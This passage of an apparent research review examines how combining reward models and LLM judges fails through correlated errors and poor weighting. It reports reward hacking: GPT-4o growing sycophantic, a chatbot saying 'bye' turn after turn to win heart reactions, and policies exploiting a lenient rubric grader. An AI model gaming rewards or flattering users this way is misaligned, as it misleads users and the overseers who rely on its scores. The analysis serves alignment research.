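OpenAI's account shows that it combined several signals, that it added one from user ratings and that its staff suspect the combination, but not that the ratings signal caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that memory may also have contributed in some cases. It doesn't give the weights or any results from training without each change. The incident also differs from the brevity experiments because a signal that favours agreement over accuracy has an error even before it is combined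 with others. Part of the remedy OpenAI planned in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* was to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

A Meta study provides the measurements that OpenAI's account lacks, though for a different behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which chatbot responses would get a heart reaction from users. They added its score to rewards for helpfulness and safety, kept the weights of those two rewards at 0.7 and 0.3, and tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

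| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | — | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with actual changes in heart reactions. But a heart is only a proxy for a good response, and a larger weight increased the reward for exploiting the difference. Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing a lower weight. They suggest that rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, much like gating, might work better.

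### Bad weighting or correlated error

One objection to this argument is that it describes bad weighting, and that bad weighting isn't evidence of correlated errors. The second point is correct, because this failure can occur even when the length and correctness checks make no errors. A developer could therefore measure ρ perfectly and still miss the failure. For the same reason, the brevity experiments are not evidence that reward models share mistakes.

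Reducing the easy reward's weight can prevent the failure, but how far it must be reduced depends on the prompt. In the simplified model, basic policy-gradient training favours the primary behaviour whenever the easy reward's weight is less than p times the hard reward's, where p is the policy's success rate on that prompt. Giving the easy reward half the weight of the hard one is therefore enough where the policy succeeds 90% of the time, but not where it succeeds 5% of the time. GRPO makes choosing a weight harder still, because its normalization can cancel the weight's effect on difficult prompts.

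Experiments with fixed weights gave mixed results. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.616, but Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.040. Yuan and colleagues doubled the weight on accuracy relative to formatting and length. This raised final accuracy from 37.5% to 45.9%, which was still ten points below the untrained model. Better weights help, but the form of the rule and the optimizer's normalization matter too.

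To tell a combining failure from a shared error, developers can start by plotting each reward separately during training. If the combining rule causes the failure, the total rises while at least one reward falls, as accuracy did for Yuan and colleagues. If the scorers share an error, all the scores can rise while an outside measure of quality gets worse, as happened when Zhou's three judges all accepted more wrong answers.

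Two further experiments would better separate the causes. The first keeps the scorers and changes the combining rule. An error that affects every scorer equally stays the same under any weights that sum to 1, whereas a failure caused by the rule should respond to gating or to a large enough change in the weights. The second experiment keeps the rule and replaces a learned scorer with an exact check. If the policy still collapses, errors in that scorer can't be the cause.

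For GPT-4o, the most informative evidence would be the primary signal's score over the course of the update's training. If the score fell as the model became more sycophantic, that would support OpenAI's explanation that other signals had outweighed the primary one. If it held steady or rose, that would suggest that the primary signal also rewarded agreement, as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did. OpenAI has published neither those scores nor a comparison run trained without those ratings.

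## How much error current reward models share

The benefit of combining reward models depends largely on ρ, the correlation between their errors. Most of the evidence on ρ is indirect and comes from testing several reward models for the same bias, such as giving longer answers higher scores, and counting how many have it. Fewer studies measure ρ directly by correlating the models' errors on individual responses.

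### Five reward models, bias by bias

Fein and colleagues ran the same tests on five public reward models. Three come from the developer Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and one from the OpenAssistant project. The OpenAssistant model, a DeBERTa model from 2023, is the oldest. At the time, Skywork's Llama model led RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models. Most of the questions came from four multiple-choice sets covering school mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and academic subjects.

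| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is padded (points) | Listed option it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63% | 9.4 | +34.2 | Last |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 58% | 22.6 | −25.0 | First |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 30.6 | −11.8 | First |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 27.1 | −7.5 | First |
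| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 23.1 | −13.9 | First |

All five models often agreed with wrong suggestions on questions they could answer, though the rate varied with the subject. The Skywork Llama model agreed with 51% of wrong suggestions in school mathematics but 12% in one general-knowledge set.

To test hedging, the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and compared it with a wrong answer stated plainly. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. In school mathematics, the Skywork Llama model ranked the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Every model lost accuracy, so hedging and sycophancy are the two clearest candidates for a shared error in these tests.

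Whether the models share a length bias is less clear. Padding had opposite effects on the old model and the four newer ones, yet all five tended to give longer responses higher scores on RewardBench 2, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. Those figures pool responses to different prompts, and some of the longer responses may have been better. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged only 0.10 in absolute value. The same reward model can therefore appear to overrate length in one test and underrate it in another.

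The team also tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they calculated how much more probable a response was under that model than under the others, then correlated the result with the reward. Across 4,800 responses, the correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though some pairings of a reward model with a language model reached 0.2 to 0.4. Averaging absolute values drops the sign, so the average doesn't show whether two reward models favour the same style.

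### Bold text, lists, exclamation marks and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference models favor formatting when the content is the same. For each format, they made 200 pairs by removing it from responses that contained it, then had seven preference models choose between the two versions. The seven included GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge, and Zephyr, a chat model whose own probabilities served as the reward. The table shows how often each model chose the formatted version, with ties counted as half. A model with no bias would score about 50%.

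| Preference model | Bold | List | Exclamation mark | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 80.5% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise Llama 3 model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 64.3% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 34.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 28.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 72.0% | 26.5% |

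Six of the seven reward models favoured bold text. Five favoured lists, and the other two were neutral. They split four to three on exclamation marks, while three clearly favoured emojis and three clearly disfavoured them. An ensemble of these models would probably still overrate bold text, but their emoji preferences would partly cancel.

The seven models are not all independent, because OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several biases. The two still have similar profiles, though the extra training reduced the preference for bold text and strengthened the preference for lists.

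### A bias in every model is not an error correlation

Neither study measures ρ. A bias that appears in every model shows that the models fail in the same way, but not that they fail on the same responses. For example, the lowest and highest sycophancy rates are 24% and 63%. If both came from the same questions, the correlation between the two models' failures could be anywhere from −0.73, if the failures never coincided, to 0.42, if every failure of the less sycophantic model were also a failure of the other.

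The formatting results also show the direction of a preference but not its size. A reward model that adds a hundredth of a point for bold text would score the bold version higher in every otherwise identical pair, but the bonus would rarely change which of two responses with different content scores higher.

ρ depends on how much of each model's error the bias explains. Suppose bold text accounts for a fraction s of the error variance in each of two models, and the rest of their errors are unrelated. If both models overrate bold text, their error correlation is s. If one overrates it and the other underrates it by the same amount, the correlation is −s, and averaging the two scores removes the bias.

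By this measure, some well-known biases are small on ordinary responses. A correlation of 0.1 between style and score means style explains 1% of the variance in scores. If half of the variance in scores is error, style explains 2% of the error. Even if every reward model favoured the same style, this would add only 0.02 to ρ. The same calculation applies to length among responses to one prompt.

Optimization can turn a small bias into a large source of error. If a policy's answers start to vary five times as widely in length, length bias contributes 25 times as much error variance. A bias that explained 2% of the error variance then explains about a third of it, and if the reward models share that bias, the correlation between their errors (ρ) also rises.

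### Direct measurements on reward models

Afrin and Shihab's panel of four reward models consisted of one built on Gemma, one built on Mistral, and two DeBERTa models. The panel's effective number of independent models was 1.56 on responses from one small language model and 1.49 on responses from another, which correspond to average error correlations of 0.52 and 0.56. A pair of DeBERTa models counted as only 1.09 to 1.16 independent models, which implies a higher correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

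If the four models have similar error variances, these figures imply correlations of about 0.5 between models from different families, lower than those within the DeBERTa family. That would be a reason to mix families, but Afrin and Shihab don't conclude this, because every two-model panel they tested came from the DeBERTa family.

These values also depend on which reward model was used as the ground truth. Afrin and Shihab compared two candidates, one built on Llama and one on Mistral. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so a shared-error estimate for open-ended prompts could change a great deal with the choice of model. The negative correlation is also evidence against a large error shared by these two models. If both scores track quality and their errors are unrelated to it, the scores can be negatively correlated only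 if the errors are too.

Their test with exact answers needs no reference model, but it measures the benefit of an ensemble instead of ρ. Averaging five models gave a gain of 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the three alternatives (the worst-case rule, a penalty for disagreement, and weights based on the estimated error covariances) did detectably better than the plain mean, though 120 problems are too few to reveal a small improvement.

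### Errors shared by language-model judges

Studies of language models as judges or test-takers are much larger. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority label. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. On two similar sets of items, they were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48.

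Kohli also used 1,000 pairs of responses from the original RewardBench, where a judge picks the better response, much as a reward model does. On these pairs, the correlation was 0.44 and the effective number was 1.99. A majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached 99.5%.

Choosing judges from different developers reduced correlation only a little. In the first test, pairs from the same developer had an average correlation about 0.05 higher than pairs from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. On RewardBench, the gap was larger, at 0.11. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation in the first test from 0.39 to 0.46.

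Even unrelated judges could show such correlations, since all judges tend to fail on difficult items. To check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the original correlation.

Ten simulated human raters had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, but this comparison favours people because the human majority defines the right answer. When most people make the same mistake, it counts as correct, and any judge that avoids it is marked wrong.

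In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of the excess agreement would probably appear among people too. These figures also don't show how often two models get the same question wrong.

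Another of their tests is closer to reward modelling, because the models gave ratings instead of picking options. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating to get its error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. However, a single human rating is noisy, and subtracting it adds the same noise to every model's measured error. If that noise had the same variance as a model's own error, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.65.

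Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The team therefore used

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, those with higher accuracy made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

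Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, after controlling for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. In joint selection, the policy is also a language model. If it tends to make the same mistakes as its judges, they will miss those mistakes more often than their overall accuracy suggests.

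Using a different kind of judge may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with two commercial decision models from different vendors as rubric judges. Errors were correlated between the two kinds of model, and the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

### Why correlation does not give the chance that all fail

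A worst-case rule or a unanimous vote fails when every model on the panel makes the same mistake. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine the probability of this, so an average of those correlations cannot either.

Correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often all the judges are wrong together. In an invented example, three judges are each wrong half the time, and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. If the judges are fully independent, all three are wrong one time in eight. If the third judge is instead wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three are wrong one time in four. If the third judge is wrong whenever exactly one of the first two is wrong, and right otherwise, the three are never all wrong together.

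Chen argues that the practical danger comes from a small set of items on which every judge fails. Suppose all judges fail on 5% of items, and each fails independently on 20% of the rest. The correlation between two judges' errors is then only 0.17, and ten judges are equivalent to four independent ones. However many judges the developer adds, they will still all fail together on at least 5% of items. A standard statistical model fitted to the same pairwise correlation would predict that joint failures disappear as the panel grows.

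Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems. All the models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, whereas statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations between their errors predicted about 2%. The discrepancy was absent for pairs and grew with the number of models, so it matters less for an ensemble of five than for a pool of 67. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and errors in the answer key could also make every model appear wrong.

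Whether all the models failed on the same question depended more on the answer format than on the subject. At least one model correctly answered each of the 130 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for written answers, all the models failed on 10. With only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. Most text that reward models score is open-ended, so the written version is probably the better guide to their shared errors, although a panel of five language models graded those answers.

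### How far judges stand in for reward models

Reward models and prompted judges start from many of the same language models, and on RewardBench they do the same task. Kohli's RewardBench results for judges therefore make it implausible that reward models from different developers have nearly independent errors, but they don't establish the size of the correlation. It could be higher than for judges, because reward models trained on overlapping sets of comparisons can share errors that judges lack. It could also be lower, because judges share some mistakes, such as misreading an instruction about how to apply a label, that a model trained only to output a score can't make.

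The numbers also measure different things. Judges give verdicts that are right or wrong, while reward models give scores, and verdicts can be much less correlated than the continuous tendencies behind them. In Chen's mathematics data, the average correlation was 0.53 for right and wrong answers and 0.78 for the underlying tendency. Using Kohli's 0.44 in the formula for averaged scores could therefore overstate how much averaging helps.

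None of these correlation estimates use responses from a policy trained against the same scorers. This matters because, in Zhou's experiment with three judges, wrong answers that all three accepted became more common as training went on.

### Where the shared error comes from

The evidence is most direct for **preference data**, because an experiment changed only the data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues started with about 71,600 comparisons, with examples of the target format removed, and added pairs in which the formatted response was always the preferred one. Adding roughly 500 such pairs, or 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. For lists, about 100 pairs raised the preference from 51% to 71.5%. Developers often reuse public datasets, so a few hundred unrepresentative comparisons could give many reward models the same bias.

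This explanation only partly fits existing models. FsfairX's bias against emojis and exclamation marks matches its training data, where both are slightly rarer in preferred responses. Zephyr's biases don't match its training data well, although Zhang, Xiong and colleagues say they do. Preferred responses in that dataset have lists more often and exclamation marks less often, but Zephyr showed no bias for or against lists and a bias towards exclamation marks.

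Random errors in the labels may also push separately trained reward models toward the same shortcut, such as favouring longer responses. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a growing share of comparisons. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped. At that point the labels carry no information about what people prefer, so the dependence on length must come from the starting model, the training procedure or chance.

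Experiments suggest that **base models** are also a source of shared error. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical comparisons kept different value biases if they started from different base models. An earlier paper, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), concluded that reward models appear to inherit idiosyncratic biases from pretraining. Two models built on the same base should therefore share some of these biases. Kim and colleagues found that, in the larger of the two multiple-choice collections, a shared architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points and a shared developer raised it by 6.6.

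Three of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested allow a rough comparison of the two causes. The Skywork and Allen Institute Llama models start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama family but had different reward training, and their sycophancy rates were 31% and 58%. The Skywork Llama model and the other 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had the same reward training but different bases, and their rates were 31% and 24%. The results for padding follow the same pattern. This comparison suggests that training data and methods matter more than the base model for these biases, but it includes only three models.

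**Rater habits** are harder to isolate. In a set of about 50,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses, bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred responses and 4.5% of rejected ones, and preferred responses were longer (192 words against 160). But stronger chatbots may both format more and answer better, so these figures don't prove that people reward the formatting itself. The evidence that GPT-4 rewards formatting is better, because it favoured all four formats in the table when the content was the same. Reward models trained on GPT-4's labels could learn those preferences even if no human shares them.

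Capability itself may be another cause of shared errors. In the judge studies, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even after accounting for developer and architecture, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure. Neither result shows why. If the trend holds for reward models, replacing every member of an ensemble with a better one would reduce the total error but increase the proportion that the members share.

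## Whether reward models for different objectives make different errors

Reward models that score different qualities may make less correlated errors than models that score the same quality, because they learn from different labels. For example, a model that looks for dangerous advice and a model that checks facts may be less likely to fail on the same responses. However, adding scores for two objectives differs from averaging two estimates of the same thing, and the total can be less reliable than either score alone if the errors are even moderately correlated.

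### Adding objectives instead of averaging estimates

In an invented example, a system selects on the sum of a helpfulness score and a safety score. For each objective, the true quality and the error both have variance 1, and errors are unrelated to qualities. Let τ be the correlation between the two qualities and ρ the correlation between the two errors. The sum then has quality variance 2(1 + τ) and error variance 2(1 + ρ), so

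quality's share of the score variance = (1 + τ) / (2 + τ + ρ)

| What the system selects on | τ | ρ | Correlation between the two scores | Quality's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score alone | – | – | – | 0.50 |
| Two objectives, nothing shared | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two objectives, shared error | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Two conflicting objectives, shared error | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
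| Two related objectives, separate errors | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Two models of the same objective | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The share rises above one half only if the qualities are more strongly correlated than the errors. Two models of the same target always meet that condition unless their errors are identical, because τ is 1. Models of two different objectives may not meet it, because both errors enter the total while the qualities can be unrelated, or can conflict and partly cancel. Han and colleagues saw such a conflict when they put more weight on predicted heart reactions and the safety and helpfulness scores both fell.

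The second objective can be worth keeping even when the share is low. In the conflicting case, with normal distributions and the best of 16 responses, selecting on the sum raises the two qualities by a combined 0.86 on average. Selecting on helpfulness alone raises helpfulness by 1.25 but lowers safety by 0.62, a net gain of about 0.6. Selecting on the sum therefore gives better responses, though the sum overstates their combined quality by 2.76.

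As with two models of the same objective, we can infer little about the models' errors from the correlation between their scores. In the worst case, where the qualities conflict and the models share errors, the scores have a correlation of 0.05 and look almost independent.

### Where a combined reward stops being useful

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) believe their paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, is the first to study overoptimization in composite rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the generated line's words and phrasing match those of the line a person wrote. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the generated line had the same intent as the human one, such as asking a question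 or giving information.

Neither reward is a model of human preferences. In this task, both compare the output with the same human reply, so they can share the error of scoring a good reply low because it takes the conversation somewhere else.

To represent true quality, the team averaged six other automatic measures, three of lexical quality and three of diversity. They chose these so that pushing either reward too far would lower the average, and did not try to model human preferences. Since a decline was expected by design, the experiment is useful for showing where it begins and what delays it.

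Moskovitz and colleagues trained with PPO on each of two rewards separately, without a KL penalty, using five random seeds. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell, and they call the turning point a *proxy point*. They then plotted the evaluation scores from the same runs against both rewards, fitted a smooth surface, and took its highest point. This joint point differed from the two separate proxy points, and training toward it gave better evaluation scores than training toward them.

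They attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose quality falls with the squared distance between each reward and its ideal value of 1, and both rewards start at 0. If training on intent leaves METEOR unchanged, quality peaks when intent reaches 1. If METEOR rises half as fast as intent, quality peaks when intent reaches 1.2, because METEOR is still improving after intent passes its ideal value. If METEOR falls half as fast as intent rises, quality peaks when intent reaches 0.4.

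In this mechanism, the rewards are correlated with each other as the policy changes, but their errors need not be. Moskovitz and colleagues also did not report a correlation coefficient or vary the correlation while holding other things fixed. Their result is good evidence that a developer can't find a safe limit for each reward separately and then combine the limits, but it is much weaker evidence about how much earlier the decline starts when errors are shared.

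### Weights that change during training

Their remedy is to stop pushing each reward once it reaches its proxy point. The policy stays as close as it can to the original GPT-2, subject to each reward reaching a threshold, which gives the objective

−KL(policy, starting model) + Σ μᵢ (rewardᵢ − thresholdᵢ)

The algorithm learns the weights μᵢ along with the policy. A weight rises while its reward is below the threshold and falls once the reward is above it. In the version that did best at the end of training, weights can become negative, so the algorithm pushes a reward back down when it overshoots.

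This version and one that only required each reward to reach its threshold both beat PPO with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the team chose the fixed weights from ten preliminary runs, the same number it had used to find the proxy points. A third version, which maximized the weighted sum while capping each reward, did less well, and the team attributes this to unstable training. Quality leveled off early when the thresholds were set 10% too low, and the policy overoptimized again when they were set 10% too high.

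The method needs some access to the true quality, because the proxy points can't be found from the rewards alone. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation needed by searching for the thresholds during a single run, though the search sometimes settled on a local optimum. They tested only two rewards, on one task.

Later work has focused on correlation between rewards and has mostly not examined their errors. One approach, whitening, makes the rewards uncorrelated before adding them, to avoid counting the same thing twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that this can backfire when two rewards are highly correlated and have unequal weights. For example, if two rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, standard whitening changes the effective weights to about 1.04 and −0.30, so training pushes the second reward down. If the second reward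 is the safety score, the policy learns to be less safe. The paper contains no experiments with reward models or safety rewards.

*CorrGRPO* (2026), which also adjusts for correlation, acknowledges that its normalization does not correct biased rewards. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) avoids learned scorers because their errors would add noise. As a stand-in for helpfulness, it rewards length up to 150 words, which conflicts with a reward for conciseness. Like the failures that Li and colleagues produced with valid rewards, this setup isolates conflict between objectives. In the notation above, such experiments vary τ and leave out ρ.

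### Attribute scores that rise and fall together

Human ratings of several attributes of the same response come closest to showing how objectives are related. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected such ratings at NVIDIA for *HelpSteer*, partly to stop models from favoring responses just because they were longer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is a more careful set of 21,362 responses, in which at least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes.

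| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

(Agreement is a weighted kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For helpfulness itself it was 0.79.)

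The HelpSteer2 team suggests that correctness became more important because stronger models had made nearly every response coherent, so differences in helpfulness came down to factual accuracy. Whatever the reason, a reward that adds helpfulness and correctness nearly counts the same thing twice. The team's combined score was 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, which puts about three quarters of the weight on two attributes that are nearly interchangeable in the ratings.

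Scoring correctness separately didn't reliably keep answers accurate. When the team trained a policy with PPO on this combined score, conversation quality rose slightly, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 60.3% to 56.3%. The team suspects that accuracy fell because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, so the scorer may not be the cause. A policy trained on pairs of responses that the same score had ranked highest and lowest reached 63.3% on TruthfulQA.

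The 19 objectives of ArmoRM, an open reward model, show a stronger connection with length. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it by fitting one linear layer to ratings from eight datasets, on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter language model. They report that most of the objectives were highly correlated with verbosity, though they don't give the coefficients. Any weighted sum with non-negative weights would then inherit the bias, so they replaced each objective's score with

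adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

and chose λ separately for each objective to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference set of responses.

The length adjustment removes any reward that correlates with length, including reward given to longer answers because they are better. It also holds only for responses like those in the reference set, and a policy in training soon produces different ones. It doesn't correct other biases, such as the finished model's strong preference for bold text.

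The difference between ArmoRM's correlations with verbosity and the 0.06 in HelpSteer2 at most suggests that the reward model introduced the connection. ArmoRM's objectives come from many datasets with different raters, some of whom may really have preferred longer answers.

### Related qualities, halo or shared error

Attribute scores can be correlated without sharing errors, because the attributes themselves can be correlated. A wrong answer to a factual question is usually unhelpful, so good scorers should give similar scores for correctness and helpfulness. Checks against known answers can show that scores reflect real quality, although such scores can still share errors. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, solutions that reached the right answer satisfied 12.5% of the bonus criteria, while those that reached a wrong answer satisfied none.

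Another explanation is the halo effect, known from research on human raters since the 1920s. A rater's overall impression influences every separate score, so a confident, well-written answer gets a higher score for accuracy than it deserves.

The HelpSteer2 figures weakly suggest that raters who were too generous about correctness were also too generous about helpfulness. If the noise in a person's two ratings were independent, the correlation between the ratings could not exceed their reliability, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. Agreement between individual raters is 0.79 (kappa), which gives an average of three ratings a reliability of about 0.92. The measured correlation is 0.94, but the excess is small, and kappa only approximates the reliability that the calculation needs.

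If halo comes from each rater's idiosyncratic impression, a reward model trained on many raters will mostly average it out. But if raters' impressions follow something visible in the text, such as a confident tone, the model can learn to reward that feature under every attribute, so the scores for different attributes share an error.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo, the tendency of a judge's overall impression to affect its marks on separate criteria, in twelve language models that marked 977 Portuguese exam essays on five competencies. The raw marks for different competencies had correlations of 0.48 to 0.79. Because good writers tend to be good at several things, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each mark from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The differences between the actual and predicted marks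 had an average correlation of 0.26 between competencies, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

Trained human raters showed at least as much halo as the language models when both marked two sets of English essays on the same traits. On one set, the language models' median halo was 0.19, and the human raters' values were 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the median was 0.37, and the human values were 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because the estimates depend heavily on how the statistical model is fitted. When it was fitted without the language models, the same human raters' halo was between 0.00 and 0.26.

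This method also misses errors that all the judges share across every competency. If every judge overrates an essay on every competency, perhaps because it is long, the fitted model includes the error in its estimate of the essay's quality, leaving nothing in the remainders. A low halo estimate therefore doesn't rule out shared error.

Better data could distinguish between the explanations. Different people could rate different attributes of the same response, so that one person's overall impression couldn't link the ratings, although a bias most people share still could. Researchers could also edit a single feature of a response. If changing a correct date to a wrong one lowers the coherence score, or padding an answer raises all five scores, something other than a real relation between the qualities is affecting the scores. The most direct option is to measure ρ, but that requires trusted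 values for two attributes of the same responses, which none of the studies above has.

Consistency between the scores can't replace checking them against correct labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that reliability coefficients computed without correct labels measure the test items and the checklist, not the judge. For example, a judge that gave every criterion the same mark would look perfectly consistent.

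### One judge for every criterion

Training on rubrics makes the problem worse, because a single judge often scores all the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues analysed 12,956 criteria written for 500 prompts, or about 26 per prompt. Averaging a judge's scores on 26 equally weighted criteria would nearly cancel its errors if they were independent. If the errors had an average correlation of 0.3, averaging would reduce them only as much as it would with about three independent criteria.

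It is uncertain how strongly the errors are correlated in practice. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.60 between five criteria meant to capture distinct qualities, across 210 attempts, and interprets this as two or three underlying factors. But these are correlations between scores rather than errors, and an attempt that is good in one respect may well be good in others. The paper also found that each criterion still added information to the final decision to accept or reject.

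*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the judge's total score as the true reward plus noise plus one joint bias term, which covers verbosity, sycophancy and claims within a response that it is good. On this view, adding criteria changes what the judge scores, but the same biases still affect the total.

Mahmoud and colleagues had one model grade all of a prompt's criteria in a single call, and tracked the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit during training. With the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Using many criteria did not prevent the policy from finding ways to satisfy the weaker grader on many of them at once.

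*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also used a single call to GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and found a similar split. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics, the training judge's score on a separate benchmark climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Many criteria were generic, such as "well-organized", so a policy could earn credit on many prompts by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary.

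One remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no criterion counts towards the reward every time. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's late-training score by 2 points on medicine and 7 on science. The method is weaker when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same behaviour and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that chance to one in two, and doing so improved the results further.

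With half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's score on science questions still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. This would be expected if dropout counters shortcuts tied to particular criteria but doesn't reduce the judge's general leniency, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends pruning redundant criteria and giving correlated ones less weight, which also doesn't address general leniency. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that a longer list of criteria creates more ways for one judgment to interfere with another.

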